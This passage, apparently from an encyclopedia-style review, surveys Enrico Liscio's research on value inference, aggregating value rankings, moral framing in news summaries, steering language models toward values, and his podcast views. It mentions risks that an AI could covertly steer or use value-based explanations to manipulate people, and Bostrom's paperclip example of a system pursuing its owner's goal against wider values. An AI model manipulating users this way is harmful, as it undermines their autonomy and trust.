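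The strategy did not beat either baseline. With all three, the classifier approached its best possible score once it had about 30% of the motivations, and the estimated rankings improved at a similar pace. One problem was that the strategy tended to pick people who had written little, whether or not they had contradicted themselves. Someone who writes very little mentions few values, so most values tie in the ranking from motivations, and these ties alone put that ranking far from the one based on choices. The simulation also couldn't test whether being questioned helps people clarify their priorities, which is the strategy's other purpose.

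### Combining many rankings into one

A municipality needs to know what its residents as a group consider important. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the group ranking with the smallest distance to the individual ones, where a single number, p, determines how to measure distance:

Uₚ = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ × |Rᵢ(j) − R(j)|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

Rᵢ(j) is the position of value j in person i's ranking, R(j) is its position in the group ranking, and wᵢ is the person's weight. With p = 1, the formula adds up all the gaps between individual and group positions, and minimising that total gives the utilitarian result, which stays close to the majority. With p = 2, the result is the average of the individual positions. As p rises, large gaps count for more. When p is infinite, only the largest gap matters, and minimising it gives the egalitarian result.

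The formula also works for degrees of preference. In a second invented example, five residents rate their preference between freedom and safety on a scale from 0 (entirely freedom) to 1 (entirely safety), with 0.5 meaning no preference. Their answers are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, and all have equal weight.

| Method | Group preference | Sum of gaps | Largest gap | First value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
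| Utilitarian (p = 1) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Freedom |
| Average (p = 2) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Egalitarian (p = ∞) | 0.65 | 1.45 | 0.35 | Safety |

Four of the five residents lean towards freedom, but the egalitarian method ranks safety first because it takes the midpoint between the two most extreme answers. If the fifth resident had answered 0.6, the egalitarian result would have been 0.45 and freedom would have ranked first.

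Real data from the European Values Study gave a similar result. Lera-Leri and colleagues compared how strongly 34 countries prefer religiosity to permissiveness, measured by the share of citizens who consider religion important in their lives. With countries weighted by population, the utilitarian result was 0.444, which put permissiveness first. The egalitarian result was 0.580, the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), which put religiosity first. Population does not affect the egalitarian result because the weights drop out when p is infinite. With equal weights, religiosity came first even under the utilitarian method, but narrowly, at 0.504.

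The Dutch survey exposed a different difficulty, because the egalitarian method tied all five values and so gave a policy maker no basis for choosing among them. Using the same estimated rankings of 795 participants, the utilitarian method put cost-effectiveness and nature and landscape joint first, with the other three values tied behind them. With p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first alone. The egalitarian method reduced the largest gap between a participant's ranking and the group's from three positions to two, but increased the average gap by 8%.

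Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined the participants' value-option matrices. The utilitarian table contained only zeros, because no value was relevant to any one option for a majority of participants, and the egalitarian table contained only 0.5s, so neither extreme distinguished between values or options. The average was more useful, showing, for example, that leadership was relevant to 45% of participants when they considered letting the municipality take the lead.

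### Technical and political choices

Lera-Leri and colleagues provide algorithms that find the group ranking for a given p and set of weights. They can also calculate the value of p at which results become closer to the egalitarian outcome than to the utilitarian one. In the Dutch survey, this value is about 3.

The choice of p is political, since it determines how far the majority should give way to the people furthest from it. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave p to the decision-maker and suggest first plotting the consequences of different values of p. The choice of weights is political too. Switching between counting countries equally and by population was enough to reverse the utilitarian result in the European data. Some decisions that look technical also affect whose priorities count. For example, only 58 motivations linked cost-effectiveness to becoming a major energy supplier. With a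 threshold of 60 motivations instead of 20, cost-effectiveness would no longer have been relevant to every option, or automatically first in the rankings from choices.

In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) question whether a formula is always a suitable way to combine people's values. Two people may both put security first, but one wants more citizens to own guns and the other wants strict gun control. Averaging their interpretations could produce a group view of security that neither accepts. Abia and colleagues suggest that people should sometimes work out shared values through discussion, for instance when a public body has to reconcile cultural differences.

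Insisting on a single group ranking is also a political choice. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) used the estimates for 876 participants in the Dutch survey to form several groups, each with its own agreement. Every participant has a limit on how far an agreement may depart from their own priorities. Software agents representing the participants link with others within those limits and gradually adjust until each linked group agrees. With the limits set at the median distance between participants, this produced eight groups, one of which ranked becoming a major energy supplier first while another ranked it last.

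The group agreements were generally closer to their members' priorities than a single consensus was, as one would expect when people can split up. But the researchers calculated the limits from the data and did not ask participants how much they would concede. Stricter limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, which would work only if people with similar priorities live near each other.

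## Making AI act on people's values, and Liscio's public positions

Since his doctorate, Liscio has worked more on what a language model should do with people's values. In the simplest case, it should preserve them. For example, a journalist might quote campaigners' condemnation of a climate plan word for word to convey how strongly they object. A summary that mentions only that they criticised the plan is accurate but loses the strength of their objection.

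### News summaries that keep the moral framing

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, call this use of morally charged language *moral framing*. As part of Liscio's AlgoSoc work on the media, they tested how to make language models preserve it. They used 400 English-language news articles in which annotators had already marked every word for an event or action as morally charged or neutral. About a fifth of these words were morally charged.

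The researchers set aside 60 articles for testing and asked three open models to summarise each in at most 200 words, using five kinds of prompt. Llama 3 70B did best on automatic quality measures, so the researchers gave its summaries to human judges. Crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. Eight media and communication experts rated whole summaries of 24 of the articles on the same scale.

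| Prompt | Charged words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| List the charged words, then preserve them | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Preserve the words that annotators marked | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Preserve the words that a trained classifier found | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |

Both groups of judges gave the highest average rating to the summaries based on the classifier's list. Crowd workers rated these only a quarter of a point higher than plain summaries on average, though the difference was statistically significant. Experts rated them more than a point higher, but with so few articles, their ratings did not reliably distinguish the four more elaborate prompts from each other. Automatic quality scores were about the same for all the prompts except the second, which did slightly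 worse.

The classifier had an F1 of only 0.47, yet the annotators' complete list gave no better results. Liscio and colleagues suspect that including too many charged words can leave less room for an article's main points. The number of charged words in a summary also did not correlate significantly with the crowd's ratings, so counting them cannot replace human judges.

The experts also found that some summaries added moral language to passages that the journalist had written neutrally. Such additions accounted for 23% of the comments on summaries for which the model had listed the charged words itself, but only 2% when the classifier was used. Liscio and colleagues warn that a model may project its own moral biases onto a text, and that its training data come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. Preserving the framing can also pass on an article's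 stereotypes, so they suggest offering readers a neutral summary as well.

### Users who notice that an answer does not fit

A summariser can compare its output with the article, but a chatbot has no similar record of what matters to its user. The user may not think about it either until an answer goes wrong. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) started from such answers. They recruited 12 people from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, participants kept a diary of answers that did not fit the situation, noting what they had asked, what they did about the answer and how it turned out.

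The participants then each joined one of four workshops, which lasted about three hours. They used the diaries to discuss why each incident mattered and which value was at stake, without a ready-made list of values. They also picked images that represented how they would like to deal with the model and turned these into interface ideas. One participant chose goat herding, where light guidance is sometimes enough but a few strays can ruin everything.

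Many diary entries described plain failures, such as invented sources or faulty code that ChatGPT called bulletproof. Others came closer to a conflict of values. One participant's broad request for publications on movements against slavery returned mostly American material. Another participant, who asked for advice on handling distress in a study, was uneasy when the model treated excluding people in a mental health crisis as a design flaw. Participants rarely named values in the diaries, but in the workshops they identified values including research integrity, reliability, sustainability and human care.

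They usually responded by rewording the prompt. In the workshops they imagined other options, including a world map showing where an answer's material came from and sliders for trading one value off against another. Some preferred not to use the model at all for certain tasks. Arzberger and colleagues regard not using it as a legitimate way to act on one's values.

The study's twelve participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, so it can show that such wishes exist, but not how common they are. Nobody built the interfaces, so it is unclear whether they would help. Participants often struggled to connect an incident to a value and then to a practical feature, which Arzberger and colleagues attribute partly to their broad definition of misalignment. The analysis relied mainly on what participants wrote and made, and used the recorded discussions only selectively.

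Arzberger and colleagues criticise methods that infer values from traces of behaviour, because users supply the data but have little say in how a system interprets it. This criticism does not fully apply to Liscio's thesis, where value inference also draws on people's reasons and their reflection on the results. The two approaches differ more over timing, since value inference works out people's values before a system acts on them, whereas Arzberger and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the relevant values in advance and want users to shape them while using the system.

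The criticism applies more to Liscio's experiments than to the framework, because participants in the energy study could not correct their estimated rankings. But some workshop participants did not want to keep correcting a model, and Arzberger and colleagues warn against making users repair systems they did not build. A system that made a good first guess would save users some of this work.

### Adapting to a user during a conversation

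According to VU Amsterdam, Liscio's Veni project will develop language models that recognise a user's values during a conversation and adapt their answers to them, while keeping the system transparent and the user in control. The project builds on a prototype he developed with an interaction designer to explore how people could reflect on their values and communicate them through a chatbot.

He plans to test the models with real users in two areas. One is voting advice, where the Dutch Data Protection Authority has found that popular chatbots focused disproportionately on the largest parties and rarely mentioned smaller ones. Liscio hopes that a system that represents voters' values more accurately can help them reflect on their preferences. The other is lifestyle coaching for people with diabetes, who have to balance their health against independence and daily routines. Someone who puts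 independence first might prefer a looser plan that they can manage alone.

A model that recognises a user's values also has to keep acting on them. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested this in ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and a second model playing the user. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism, which includes concern for other people's welfare, against power. They steered the assistant towards one value while the simulated user pushed for the same value or the opposite one.

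One steering method was a written instruction to the assistant. The other, *activation steering*, changes the numbers with which the model represents text internally:

h′ = h + α × a

Here h is the model's original set of numbers at one layer, and a is the difference between the average numbers for texts expressing one value and texts expressing the other. The multiplier α sets the strength and direction of the change. Each method also had an adaptive version that adjusted the steering as the conversation developed. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the same kind of internal numbers to measure which value was stronger after each answer.

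Without steering, all three assistant models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the assistant and the user pushed for opposing values, the value the model already favoured stayed ahead on average in 39 of 48 comparisons, regardless of which of them pushed for it. This count doesn't include partial successes, since steering could move a conversation far towards security without putting security ahead.

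Written instructions left the text fluent, but their effect often faded. In one set of conversations, a Qwen model was told to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Its lead for self-direction was 2.10 after the first answer but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second onwards. Activation steering tended to hold up better against a model's bias, but in some directions it reduced the answers to repetitive loops. The adaptive versions did not solve either problem.

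These results come from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Liscio and colleagues also did not check the classifier against human judgement, and real users may be less consistent than a model playing a user. For the Veni project, it is encouraging that the assistant tended to follow the user when nobody steered it the other way. But a voter who cares more about security than self-direction might get suitable advice at first, only for it to drift back towards the model's own preference.

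### A blank start within legal limits

In *Whose Values Shape AI?*, the first episode of the podcast Hybrid Society, released on 4 September 2025, Liscio explained whose values he thinks AI should follow. The hosts were Joshiya Mitsunaga and Catholijn Jonker, Liscio's *promotor*. Mitsunaga raised most of the objections, and Jonker answered some of them.

Liscio thinks AI agents should start as a "whiteboard", without preloaded values, and learn the values of the people they deal with. He compares this to a liberal democracy, where citizens may disagree about whether immigration is morally right, but laws and constitutions set limits for everyone. Agents could likewise have different priorities as long as none of them helped anyone kill or enslave people.

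Existing language models already lean towards certain values. In addition to the preferences found in Liscio's own experiments, *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model without instructions about values tended to express universalism and stimulation in particular. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) traces the values a model expresses partly to its trained weights, and also to the prompt and the model's reasoning. Liscio's blank whiteboard is therefore still a goal, and his 2026 results suggest that designers cannot yet reach it just by steering a finished model.

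One of the ten propositions accompanying his thesis calls language models "cultural technologies", which fits badly with the idea of a blank start. But Dutch doctoral propositions are meant for debate, and TU Delft requires them to be "opposable and defendable", so they may not be Liscio's settled views.

Mitsunaga asked whether an AI system trained with people's help would mainly reflect Western values. Liscio answered that agents should be free to differ within the legal limits. Jonker acknowledged the bias, noting that a request for a picture of a lawyer produces men in suits. He said a model can disclose such a bias only if people have noticed it and instructed the model to do so. Liscio added that developers have to choose whether a model reflects people as they are or as they wish they were. The objection still stands, because letting individuals follow their own values within the law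 is itself a liberal principle that some cultures would reject.

The next objection was that limits can amount to censorship. Mitsunaga mentioned the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refuses some questions about China's government. Liscio agreed that this was a danger, but pointed out that ChatGPT refuses to explain how to build a bomb and that people notice limits less when they share the values behind them. He said technology should allow for limits, but society should decide how strict they should be. His answer gives developers no way to tell a legitimate limit from censorship, and in an illiberal country, following the law may mean enforcing censorship.

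### Regulation, control and misuse

Liscio rejects the view that any regulation of AI is censorship, which Mitsunaga attributed to Elon Musk. He cited a saying he credited to Voltaire, that your freedom to move your fist ends where my nose begins. He argued that without rules, AI will favour the strong, because it repeats the majority's biases and richer people will have better access to it. This is a reason to regulate, but the rules would have to protect minorities from the majorities that usually elect lawmakers.

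Mitsunaga doubted that regulation could work for a technology that, like Bitcoin, is available everywhere online. Liscio found this hard to answer but thought regulation was still feasible, because a known company or government trains each model on particular servers and knows what data it uses. Regulators could therefore supervise training, but that would not cover what happens after a developer releases a model for public download. Liscio's steering experiments changed the internal workings of such models without retraining them.

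Mitsunaga also worried that AI could use what it learns about people's values against them. Jonker conceded that it could, and argued that people should oversee the system and be able to intervene and override it. Liscio said that researchers should work out how to control AI before making it bigger, and that systems with more self-doubt would leave more to human judgement. Both replies deal with a system that makes mistakes, but neither helps when the system works as intended and its owner uses people's values to manipulate them.

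Two of Liscio's other texts strengthen this objection. In one of the propositions, Liscio says that a recommendation is more persuasive when an AI system explains it in terms of values. A party or a company could use this to promote a policy or product to people who would otherwise reject it. In the 2026 steering paper, Liscio and colleagues warn that someone could covertly use the paper's techniques to nudge people towards particular positions, and they encourage developers to disclose any steering.

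Asked why he takes such risks, Liscio used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a powerful AI system that runs a paperclip factory. The owner tells it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it uses up all the world's iron. Any person would have understood that some iron should be left for other uses, so the owner never mentioned it. Liscio takes this to show that AI has to understand people's values as well as their instructions. But understanding is not enough, because a system could understand what the owner values and still aim only to make more paperclips.

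When Mitsunaga asked whether AI that understood human values would make more ethical decisions, Liscio said it would, or would at least make decisions that "we in the office consider ethical". This again raises the question of whose values the system follows.

### Do people have value preferences before they decide?

Liscio's first thesis proposition is that "value preferences are constructed at the time of the decision-making". If so, a system cannot simply look up a person's priorities, and trying to identify them through conversation may change them.

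Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking to a language model has this effect. In each of three rounds, 200 US adults read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it and answered a third of a Schwartz questionnaire. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner liked the current one. In the second round only, three groups of 50 first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything, and the prompt named no values.

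The researchers measured how far people put personal values ahead of social ones:

Personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Openness to change includes self-direction, and self-enhancement includes power and achievement. The two social categories are conservation, which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which includes universalism and benevolence. Each score is relative to the person's average answer, so it reflects their priorities rather than a habit of giving high ratings.

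After the conversation, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more than in the control group with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on questions with a six-point scale. Most of the change came from self-enhancement. By the third round, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group had almost disappeared.

This supports a moderate version of Liscio's proposition, in which the situation affects the priorities people bring to a decision. Rahman and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing a person's stable hierarchy of values from the priorities active during a particular judgement. On their account, people do not construct their preferences from nothing. But the return to earlier levels does not prove that a stable hierarchy exists, because participants might have constructed similar priorities again after the conversation.

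The study did not test whether the shift changed anyone's decision. Participants advised strangers, and the researchers did not score which option each participant recommended. The conversations also took longer than reading the fixed text, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect.

A chatbot that infers someone's values while discussing a choice could therefore mistake a temporary emphasis for a lasting priority. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, independently of it, or again later. In the Veni project, a voting adviser could ask users about their priorities before discussing any parties and again a few days later.
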